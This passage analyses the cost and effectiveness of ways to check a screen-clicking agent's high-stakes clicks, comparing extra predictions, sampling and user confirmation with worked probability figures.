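Suppose a task takes 50 clicks, each with an independent 2% chance of missing its target. The chance that none misses is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and on average one click misses. Suppose also that three of the clicks land on or next to a high-stakes control. The table compares several ways of checking those three, assuming that the user takes half a minute to answer a question.

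| Plan | Predictions | User's time |
|---|---|---|
| No check, or a score read from each first prediction | 50 | None |
| One crop for each of the three high-stakes clicks | 53 | None |
| One crop for every click | 100 | None |
| Ten samples for each of the three | 77 | None |
| Ten samples for every click | 500 | None |
| A question before each of the three | 50 | 1.5 minutes |
| A question before every click | 50 | 25 minutes |

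Sampling only the three high-stakes clicks avoids 423 of the 500 predictions needed to sample every click. If each call took five seconds and they ran one after another, sampling every click would add 37.5 minutes to the task, and sampling only those three would add a little over two. Comparing screenshots before all 50 clicks would add at most five seconds in total, so there is little reason to limit that check to the high-stakes ones.

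The other 47 clicks still contain 0.94 misses on average, with a 61% chance of at least one. Most of these misses would only waste time, and a score such as PACE, which needs no extra predictions, can identify the most doubtful clicks for a few extra crops. Rechecking the five lowest-scoring ordinary clicks and all three high-stakes clicks would bring the total to 58 predictions.

Some of the 47 may be more dangerous than they look. The software may fail to recognise a delete icon, or a click meant for a search box may land on "Pay now" at the other end of the screen. To catch the second kind, the software has to choose which clicks to check based on what is under the predicted point. It does this before every click, so it must use a method that takes little time and compute, such as a lookup in the page's code.

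The checks on the three selected clicks also fail to catch some errors. Without any check, the chance that at least one of the three clicks misses is 5.9%. A check that caught half of the misses would reduce it to about 3%, but ten samples can all agree on the same wrong button. Asking the user to confirm the three clicks takes a minute and a half of their time. That is worth it if each question shows where the click will land, because the check then doesn't depend on the model's judgement.
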